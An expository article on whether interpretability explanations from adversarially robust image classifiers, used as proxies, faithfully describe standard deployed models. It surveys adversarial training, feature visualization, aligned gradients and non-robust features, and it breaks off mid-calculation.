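# Do explanations from adversarially robust proxy models describe non-robust deployed models?

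## Robust models, standard models and how each is explained

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network trained to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. Researchers built such networks for security, because ordinary classifiers fail badly under these changes. They then noticed that pictures made to explain how a robust network works tend to look like objects, while those made from an ordinary network look mostly like noise. Several groups have since used robust networks as *proxies*, searching them for the patterns and mistakes of ordinary ones. The *deployed model* is the network whose behaviour one wants to explain. Here it is always a *standard model*, meaning one that had no adversarial training.

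### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through layers of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the output of earlier layers.

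The layer just before the class scores matters most for what follows. In ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that recurs in much of this work, that layer has 2,048 neurons. The activation of any one of them is a *neural feature*. A single linear step then turns neural features into class scores. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class *k* for an image *x* as

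$$f_k(x)=\sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)+b_k,$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is neural feature *j*, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that training gave this feature for class *k*, and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Because the formula is a sum, anyone with the weights can see how much each neuron added to a class's score. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "hummingbird", it contributes 1 to the hummingbird score. Interpreting $\phi_j$ is harder, because it is computed through dozens of non-linear layers and the formula doesn't show whether the neuron responds to a beak, a wing, a red flower or some texture that people would never notice.

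### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that differs very slightly from a correctly classified one but that the model assigns to another class. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. To find an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to choose the direction. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every colour value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and, whenever the total change exceeds the permitted size, replaces the image with the nearest permitted one.

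Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, trained a standard and a robust ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The standard model correctly classified 93.2% of unmodified test images but only 0.36% of attacked ones. The robust model correctly classified 85% of unmodified images and 64.6% of attacked ones.

*Adversarial training* builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work adopted:

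$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label of image *x*, $\delta$ for the perturbation and *L* for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation of size at most ε that most increases the current model's loss on each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the algorithm attacks a batch of images, updates the weights on the result, then attacks the next batch with the new weights. Training this way takes several times as much computation because every attack step needs its own gradient.

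The robustness parameter ε sets how large the perturbations may be, and ε = 0 is standard training. The meaning of a given ε depends on how size is measured. Many of the robust models in interpretability research use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With ε = 3, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values can move each by 3/√150,528, or about 0.008. That is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too small a change to see. The same ε also allows the attacker to turn three pixels from black to white if the rest stay unchanged. The other common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each value separately, so ε = 4/255 allows every value to change by up to four brightness steps.

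Training against even these small changes lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) provides the best-controlled measurement, varying only ε while keeping the architecture and training schedule fixed. The table gives accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images for three networks of increasing capacity, under ℓ2 training.

| ε (ℓ2) | Even change per colour value, in brightness steps | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, four times as wide |
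|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.79% | 75.80% | 77.91% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 65.49% | 73.16% | 76.52% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 69.67% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 65.20% |

At ε = 3 the ResNet-50 loses 13 points of accuracy. The smallest network loses almost 17 and the widest about 8, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification. Very small values of ε barely reduce accuracy, and at ε = 0.03 the ResNet-50 reaches 75.76%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some of the loss may be unavoidable, because some features that predict the label in natural images are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

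### Three kinds of explanation

The oldest way to explain a prediction is to find the pixels it is most sensitive to. The input gradient measures this sensitivity directly, giving the rate at which the loss or a class score changes with each colour value. A gradient drawn as an image is called a *heatmap*. Tsipras and colleagues plotted such gradients for standard and robust models, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The standard models' gradients were speckle with no visible pattern, while the robust models' gradients followed the edges of the object.

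More elaborate heatmap methods are designed to reduce the speckle. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, which represents missing information, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. Boychev applied this to the two CIFAR-10 networks, and the robust model's maps were still smoother. Any heatmap shows where in the image the network is sensitive but not what it detected there, so a bright patch on a bird's head could mean the beak, the colour or the blurred background behind it.

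*Feature visualization* shows what a neuron or class score responds to. It starts from noise, a grey field or an unrelated photograph and changes the pixels step by step to push the chosen number as high as possible. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. With the standard model, the activation went up, but the resulting image often looked like the starting image or else showed abstract patterns that were hard to make out. The procedure is an adversarial attack aimed at a neuron, and a standard network's activations can rise a great deal without any visible change to the image. With the robust model, recognizable patterns such as stripes or red limbs appeared, and the same neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images.

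The class-score version can reveal something about the training data. *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions* (Roberts and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) starts with random noise and optimizes it towards single ImageNet classes in a robust ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 35 (about 23 brightness steps per value, if spread evenly). Optimizing for "jay" produced blue plumage and wing stripes, while "white shark" produced what looks like a dive cage. The paper suggests that many of the shark photographs were taken from inside one.

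Adding constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image during the optimization, can produce tidier pictures from standard models. Engstrom and colleagues object that one can then no longer tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraint, which is meant to make images look natural. They also found these pictures much harder to recognize than those from a robust model with no constraints, even when they used VGG16, the standard architecture that gave them the best pictures.

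The third kind of explanation uses real photographs and requires no optimization. One runs a large set of them through the network and keeps those that most activate the chosen neuron. The results are legible for both standard and robust models because they are photographs, but they do not always have anything evident in common. For two randomly chosen neurons of their robust model, Engstrom and colleagues found that the most activating test images contained the same concept as the visualization. They were less hopeful about standard networks, citing earlier work on GoogLeNet, an older architecture, in which neurons in this layer could not be matched to meaningful ideas.

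Photographs also include the scene around an object. If the top images for a neuron all show hummingbirds hovering at feeders, the neuron may respond to the bird, the feeder, or both, and more photographs of the same kind will not show which. A visualization that starts from plain grey can help separate them, because everything that appears in it comes from the network. This is why Neuhaus and colleagues wanted a robust model for their search. They write that a non-robust one would yield only "semantically meaningless adversarial noise" at this step.

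### The readable model is rarely the one in use

They wanted to find *spurious features* in ImageNet, features that co-occur with a class without being part of it and that a model uses to predict the class. They looked for these features in a robust ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 57.4%, then applied their findings to standard models with accuracies from 81% to almost 90%. Few people would deploy a classifier that gets 43 images in 100 wrong when they can download one for free that gets 13 wrong, so the model that needs inspecting is usually not the robust one that is easy to inspect.

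Adversarial training accounts for roughly 18 points of that difference, since a standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76%. The rest comes from newer architectures, better training recipes and more data. The distinction matters for a proxy because architecture is one more way it can differ from the deployed model.

The accuracy gap between robust and standard models has since narrowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models. The robust models' average clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Over the same years the best standard model improved from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the gap between the robust average and the best standard model shrank from 25 points to under 14. Compared with standard networks of the same architecture, the 30 robust models are 8.5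 points less accurate on average. That figure probably understates the gap, because for several architectures Bunzel took the standard accuracy from an early training recipe that later ones have improved on.

Individual architectures show the same decline. Under ℓ∞ training with ε = 4/255, the 2020 ResNet-50 lost 12 points (75.80% to 63.86%). *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) puts the loss at roughly 10 points for XCiT, a family of transformer networks that reach 80% to 83% with standard training. The loss is about 6 points for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network. Neuhaus and colleagues list the standard version at 84.8%, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust version at 78.8% on a sample of 1,000 images. The strongest of the four robust models in that study, a Swin-L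 transformer, has 79.7% clean accuracy and keeps 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. These numbers are current but have hardly changed in two years, and the newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel used dates from 2024.

Further gains have required far more resources. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, compared with about a million in ImageNet. It reaches 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images, and the latter is higher than many standard models in use. Standard models with comparably large training sets reach 88% to 90% on clean images, so even at this scale the robust model is about 4 to 6 points less accurate.

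The best robust models of 2026 are far more accurate than the 57.4% network used in the spurious-feature search, so anyone starting such a search today could pick a stronger proxy. Its accuracy would be closer to the deployed model's, but that alone would not show that the two models are right or wrong for the same reasons.

Neuhaus and colleagues optimized a uniform grey image to raise one component (a weighted combination of neural features) of the robust model's "hummingbird" score. The resulting image shows a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one is visible in another 15%. A standard model trained on the same photographs could learn the same shortcut, but it can also use faint patterns that adversarial training rules out, so it may have little need of the feeder. The robust model's image therefore leaves open whether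 the standard model would also classify a photograph of a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

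## Readable, faithful and transferable explanations

The feeder image is readable because anyone can recognize a bird feeder. It is faithful to the robust model only if that model's hummingbird score depends on feeders. Even then, it may not be true of the deployed model, which was not used to produce it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, 2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need it. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the better-looking explanations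 and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the classifier made its predictions.

### Four premises and a claim of coverage

Inferring a deployed model's errors from a robust model's explanation requires four premises. Treating the robust model's features as a complete list requires a fifth, coverage. The table gives a test for each in the hummingbird case.

| Claim | Test |
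|---|---|
| 1. The explanation is faithful to the robust model. | Add feeders to photographs or remove them, and record how the robust model's hummingbird score changes. |
| 2. The deployed model can detect the same feature. | Train a linear classifier on the deployed model's neural features to separate photographs with feeders from those without. |
| 3. The deployed model relies on the feature. | Add or remove feeders and record how the deployed model's output changes. |
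| 4. It relies on the feature enough to make the same errors. | Show it photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and count how many it labels "hummingbird". |
| Coverage: the proxy lacks nothing important to the deployed model. | List features the deployed model relies on, without using the proxy, and check how many of them the proxy relies on too. |

A model can detect a feature without relying on it. For example, some of its neurons may respond to feeders because feeders help it recognize another class, but have weights close to zero for "hummingbird". A model can also rely on a feature without making errors because of it. If the finch score for a photograph is 5 points above the hummingbird score, and adding a feeder raises the hummingbird score by 3, the output scores change but the model still predicts "finch".

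The tests for reliance and shared errors use the deployed model itself, so their results hold even if the robust proxy's explanation was misleading. Researchers who run them need the proxy only to suggest what to test, and a bad suggestion wastes some effort. The premises matter much more when people read the proxy's explanation as a description of the deployed model without testing that model.

A proxy may rely on a feature that the deployed model does not use (a *false alarm*) or ignore one that the deployed model relies on (a *miss*). Testing the proxy's features on the deployed model can expose false alarms but not misses, because features the proxy ignores are never tested. If a search of the proxy found 100 features and 80 of them caused the deployed model to make errors, the false-alarm rate would be 20%, but the number of misses would still be unknown. The faint predictive patterns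 that adversarial training suppresses are an obvious place to look for misses.

### Why robust gradients resemble objects

The first premise concerns only the robust model, and most of the evidence for it comes from input gradients. Heatmaps plot these gradients or their averages, and feature visualization follows them step by step. Researchers call a gradient *perceptually aligned* when it looks to people like parts of the relevant object. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) adds the practical criterion that changing an image to raise the probability of a class should produce features that people associate with that class.

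*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation for why robust models have such gradients. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible images. Random colour values almost always give static, and a random change to a photograph just adds static to it. The paper therefore treats realistic images as a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Any small change to a photograph then has a part that runs along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the surface leads to another realistic image, perhaps with a slightly longer wing, while the perpendicular part adds only unrealistic noise.

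A model *f* is *off-manifold robust* if its output responds much less to the perpendicular part of a random change than to the whole change. In symbols,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\le\rho,$$

where *u* is random noise, $u_{\text{off}}$ is its perpendicular part and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller ρ is, the less the model responds to unrealistic noise. A matching condition describes the gradient:

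$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho.$$

Here $P_x$ keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface at *x*, so the fraction is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from the part pointing off the surface.

They prove that for very small noise these two conditions are equivalent, with the same ρ. A tiny change to the input changes the output by the dot product of that change with the gradient. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the average squared change in output is proportional to the gradient's squared length, and the part due to perpendicular noise alone is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. The two fractions are therefore equal, so a model mostly ignores unrealistic noise exactly when its gradient looks like a realistic change to the image.

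The theorem does not explain why adversarial training would produce such a model, since this training penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that only sensitivity along the surface helps a model classify the training photographs, so training can remove sensitivity off the surface without making classification much worse. They acknowledge that they have not derived this rigorously, and their explanation is less plausible if faint patterns that people can't see also predict the class.

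Their experiments fit the account, though. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by several robust methods, including adversarial training, and estimated the surface with a separate network. As they gave robustness more weight, the networks became less sensitive to off-surface noise, while their sensitivity to realistic changes stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity to realistic changes also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

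Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment without asking people by comparing each classifier's gradients with the *score*, the direction of change that makes an image more probable under the data distribution. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images, by subtracting the noisy input from the model's cleaned-up output. They measured similarity with LPIPS, a metric that compares how a small image network, AlexNet, responds to two pictures. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. It also rose with robustness across a set of pretrained robust ImageNet models.

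The peak could be at a low ε. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks with different perturbation limits and found aligned gradients even in networks that were not very robust to attacks. These networks lost only a little accuracy on unmodified images. However, Aggarwal and colleagues judged alignment by eye. The LPIPS measurements show alignment rising gradually with no clear threshold, and the least robust networks measured that way did not have aligned gradients. Still, the 2020 result suggests that many proxies are more robust than they need to be. In the ResNet-50 series described earlier, training with ε = 0.5 reduced accuracy by under 3 points, while training with ε = 3 reduced it by 13. Choosing the smallest ε that gives readable explanations would therefore keep the proxy's accuracy much closer to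 the deployed model's, though even a small ε may change which features a network relies on.

### Whether the gradient describes the model or its data

The diffusion model in that comparison had no access to the classifiers. If its score closely resembles a robust classifier's gradient, much of the same picture could have come from the training photographs alone. For example, the robust ResNet-50's image of a white shark includes a dive cage, but a generative model trained on the same photographs would probably draw cages too. The cage shows that cages are common in shark photographs, but not how much the classifier depends on them.

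Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already raised this problem for classifiers in general. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function *g(x)* to every class score leaves every probability unchanged, because *g(x)* cancels out of this fraction. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything. Neuron contributions can change in the same way. In the earlier example, a neuron with an activation of 2 added 1 to the hummingbird score. If its weight rises by 1 for every class, it adds 3 instead, without changing any prediction or probability.

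Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the structure in a class score's gradient comes from a model of the data that the classifier learns unintentionally. On this reading, the class score $f_k(x)$ is, up to a constant, the log-probability of image *x* among images of class *k*. They tested the idea by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, so that its gradients matched the data distribution better. The gradients became more structured, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they made the match worse, the gradients lost structure. If they are right, feature visualization of a class score searches for the most probable image of that class, and they conclude that its "utility in interpreting discriminative models may be limited".

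A researcher can avoid part of this problem by explaining why the hummingbird score is higher than the finch score, since the added function also cancels when one class score is subtracted from another. This difference is what decides the label. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests record the change in probability or accuracy instead of raw score. An aligned gradient also gives some information about the model because, by the off-manifold theorem, it implies that the model responds more to realistic changes than to noise, which is not true of most standard models.

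Aligned gradients may still highlight spurious features. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier, one built with exact knowledge of how the images in each class are distributed, has gradients confined to the parts of an image that carry information about the label, which they call the signal. A feeder that appears in 15% of hummingbird photographs is part of the signal, as is the beak. They point out that in a dataset with many diverse classes, almost any background may correlate with some class, so even the ideal classifier's gradients would not single out the object. ImageNet is such a dataset. An aligned gradient that highlights a feeder could therefore reflect a correlation in the photographs that has only a minor effect on the model's decisions.

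Readability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* points out that any image has infinitely many equally good aligned gradients. It also reports that networks trained directly to have aligned gradients become more robust, so the link between the two properties seems genuine. But that link gives no way to tell which of the many readable pictures reflects what a given model relies on.

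### What happens when researchers remove the highlighted pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the gradients of standard and robust models by deleting pixels. They first trained a network and ranked the pixels of every image by the size of its gradient. They then made two altered copies of the dataset. One kept only the top-ranked *k*% of pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked *k*%, with everything else set to zero. Finally they trained a new network on each copy and compared their accuracies on test images masked in the same way:

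$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k}.$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means that the highly ranked pixels contain more information about the class. The retraining is necessary because the original network learned from photographs and might fail on mostly blank images just because they look so different.

Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero when the masks kept less than 40% of the pixels, because the new networks had learned more from the pixels that the gradient ranked lowest. Robust ResNets did much better, and training with a larger ε raised the score further. Among small fully connected networks, the standard ones scored above zero on images of house numbers, though robust ones beat them by roughly 10 to 30 points when the masks kept 10% of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST,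 a set of small grey images of clothing, these standard networks did no better than a random ranking.

This is good but indirect evidence for the first premise. The test measures how much a new network can learn from the selected pixels, but the original network may never have used that information. The shape of the mask can also reveal the label, because a mask that follows a monkey's outline shows a monkey whatever the remaining pixels contain. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive test requires knowing in advance which features the model uses.

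So they built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless pattern of lines. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions, so both depended on the digit. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks.

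Shah and colleagues traced the extra highlighting to other images in the dataset, where the digit appears in the other position. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They also proved a version of this result for an idealized, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Each image in the proof has *d* blocks, with the informative block somewhere in the first half and only noise in the second. An optimal classifier exists whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. Its heatmap shows where the informative block can be, but not where it is in a given image.

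The standard network's gradient is accurate in that small changes to the meaningless block do alter the score. But the gradient's size shouldn't be read as importance, because deleting the whole block leaves the prediction unchanged. The experiment is encouraging for proxies. Both kinds of network relied on the digit, so the robust network's heatmap described the standard network better than the standard network's own heatmap did. However, these images contained only one feature that could predict the class, whereas photographs contain many. Comparing a proxy's heatmaps with the deployed model's is also not enough to check the proxy, since the heatmaps can differ even when the models rely on the same feature.

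Other studies are less favourable to robust gradients. In *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of traffic-sign classifiers, the adversarially trained networks gave heatmaps that were noisy and received negative scores. The standard networks also did badly, because their accuracy hardly changed as the study removed the pixels that the gradient ranked highest.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training makes heatmaps sparser but, by one measure, less stable. The measure is how much a heatmap changes relative to the change in the model's output, so a lower number means a steadier explanation. Adversarial training raised this number in all six combinations of three datasets and two heatmap methods. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many researchers treat different explanations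 of similar inputs and outputs as a sign of unfaithfulness, and by that standard the robust heatmaps were slightly worse. Smoothing the activations in an early layer lowered the number in all six combinations, but never to the standard network's level. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, it fell only to 2.54. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the smoothed heatmaps as more trustworthy, but such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

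On balance, the first premise looks sound for robust networks when the explanation is a ranking of pixels, except in the traffic-sign networks. It has much less support when the explanation is a feature visualization of one neuron in an ImageNet network, which is what most proxy research uses. The closest evidence is Engstrom and colleagues' check of two neurons, whose visualizations matched the photographs that activated them most. Anyone can easily test the premise in a particular case by adding a feeder to a photograph and running the robust model again.

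### How far two standard models differ

A faithful explanation of the robust model applies to the deployed one only if the two work alike. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many researchers assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Anyone who trusts a proxy because it classifies images much as the deployed model does is assuming half of this, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning. In the hummingbird study, even the predictions differed. The robust model was right on 57.4% of images and the weakest standard model on 81%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 23% of images.

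Even identical predictions would not guarantee that a proxy's explanations describe the deployed model. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. They start with a two-class model and an unrelated function *g*. Within each region where the model gives a single label, they raise or lower *g* by a constant until its sign matches that label. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier has the original model's labels and *g*'s gradients, except in a strip along the boundaries that can be made arbitrarily narrow.

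Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, and several groups have measured how much ordinarily trained models differ. They usually train one architecture on the same data many times and vary only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images.

Black and colleagues trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed on each of two image datasets. They compared the networks' gradient heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. As a baseline, they also compared a single network's heatmaps for different images. On microscope images of colon tissue, two networks' heatmaps for the same image had a similarity of 0.82, against a baseline of 0.18. On Fashion-MNIST, two networks' heatmaps for the same garment had a similarity of only 0.25, lower than the 0.50 for one network's heatmaps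 of different garments. Accuracy was about 92% on both datasets and hardly varied between networks.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a stricter measure. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks a heatmap came from. Consistency is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. For four small networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds, it guessed correctly about 97% of the time, which gives a consistency of roughly 0.05. For networks that diagnose fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction, and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. Support vector machines, an older kind of model with far less randomness in training, reached 0.94. The low figures exaggerate the problem somewhat,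 because the classifier can exploit any systematic difference, even between heatmaps that highlight the same lung.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of about 86% and very little spread. Networks within 3 percentage points of the best gave differing labels to up to half the test images. That figure counts every image on which even one network differed from the rest, whereas two networks that are each 86% accurate can disagree on at most 28% of images. Apicella and colleagues also compared the most important pixels for pairs of networks that gave the same answer. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the order of the training images did, though the effect was weaker for images than for tabular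 data. They caution that low overlap does not prove that the causal mechanisms differ. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found a similar pattern in text classifiers, where 40% to 60% of the most important units changed with the seed.

These differences are the baseline for judging a robust proxy. Suppose the explanations of a robust and a standard network overlap by 40%. If those of two standard networks with different seeds overlap by 45%, adversarial training has added little to the difference, but if they overlap by 90%, it has added a lot. The comparison is fair only if the architecture, data and explanation method are the same. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model, so changing the method could itself change the overlap. Black, Watson, Apicella and their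 colleagues all compared networks trained without adversarial perturbations, so their results provide the baseline but don't measure the gap between robust and standard models.

The heatmaps of standard models are unreliable, so behaviour is a better basis for comparing a proxy with the deployed model. One could search a standard network for spurious features, test them on a second standard network trained with another seed, and count how many mislead it. If only 70% did, and 65% of the features found in a robust proxy misled the deployed model, the proxy would be nearly as good a guide as another standard model.

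## Features that standard models use and robust models ignore

Unlike the differences between two standard models trained with different seeds, the difference between a robust model and a standard one is partly predictable, because adversarial training penalizes every feature that a small perturbation can reverse. If standard models get much of their accuracy from such features, every robust proxy will miss them, whatever its seed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence that standard models do rely on them this heavily, which is still the most serious argument against proxies.

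### How a feature can be useful but not robust

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. A neural feature is one example, and a measure of how furry an image looks would be another. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ > 0

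$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

A useful feature is *robust* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image. For some γ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma,$$

where Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted perturbations of *x*. A useful feature that fails this second condition, however small γ is, is a *non-robust feature*.

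Suppose furriness and a faint texture both have a usefulness of 0.6. If an attacker can reduce the usefulness of furriness by only 0.1, it falls only to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can reduce the usefulness of the texture by 1, it falls to −0.4 and the texture now indicates the wrong class. Standard training rewards both features equally, while adversarial training pushes the weight on the texture towards zero.

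### Two altered versions of CIFAR-10

The first experiment tries to remove non-robust features from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5. For each training image *x*, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's neural features for it nearly matched those for *x*:

$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2,$$

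where *g* lists the neural features. The result is an *inverted image*, which the robust network represents almost as it represents *x*. They gave it the label of *x*. Whatever remains of the starting image can't help to predict that label, because they chose the starting image without regard to class. The only useful features in the new dataset should therefore be ones that the robust network computes.

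They then trained a new network on the inverted images without adversarial attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network's features.

| Training | Unmodified images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
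| Standard, images inverted from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images inverted from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that a network can become fairly robust without adversarial training if its data contain mostly robust features. The last row is more relevant to proxies. Images inverted from a standard network mostly still look like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classifies 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

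In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new target class, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. In one version they chose the target at random, so the visible content of an image did not help predict its label. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, which made the visible content misleading. Every picture of a cat, for example, was labelled "deer" after a perturbation too small to see. A network that learned this second dataset from visible features would call real cats deer and do very badly on the original test set.

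| Network used to compute the perturbations | Random labels: accuracy | Shifted labels: accuracy | Shifted labels: test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With perturbations from a standard network, the new networks classified ordinary photographs far more accurately than the 10% expected by chance, even though the only training images a person would consider correctly labelled were those whose random target happened to be the true class. Accuracy was higher on nine groups of ImageNet animals, at 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones. When the perturbations came from a robust network, the new network mostly learned the visible pattern and classified cats as deer.

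Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They object to visualization methods that favour natural-looking pictures, because those methods hide predictive features that the model uses. They also describe adversarial training as imposing a preference on the features a model learns. A robust proxy therefore has the same problem as those visualization methods, except that the preference is in its weights.

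### A worked example with two features

A proxy can be badly misleading even when it agrees with the deployed model on most inputs, as a small calculation shows. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which each class follows a normal distribution, and the calculation uses a two-feature case of it. The label is *y* = ±1. Feature *r* has mean *y* and standard deviation 1, so it is informative but variable. Feature *n* has mean 0.1*y* and standard deviation 0.05, so its signal is small but very consistent. Given *y*, the two features are independent.

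The best linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 for *r* and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for *n*. Its score is *r* + 40*n*. For an input with *y* = +1, the average score is 1 + 4 = 5, so 80% of it comes from *n*. The variance is 1 + 40² × 0.05² = 5, and the accuracy is

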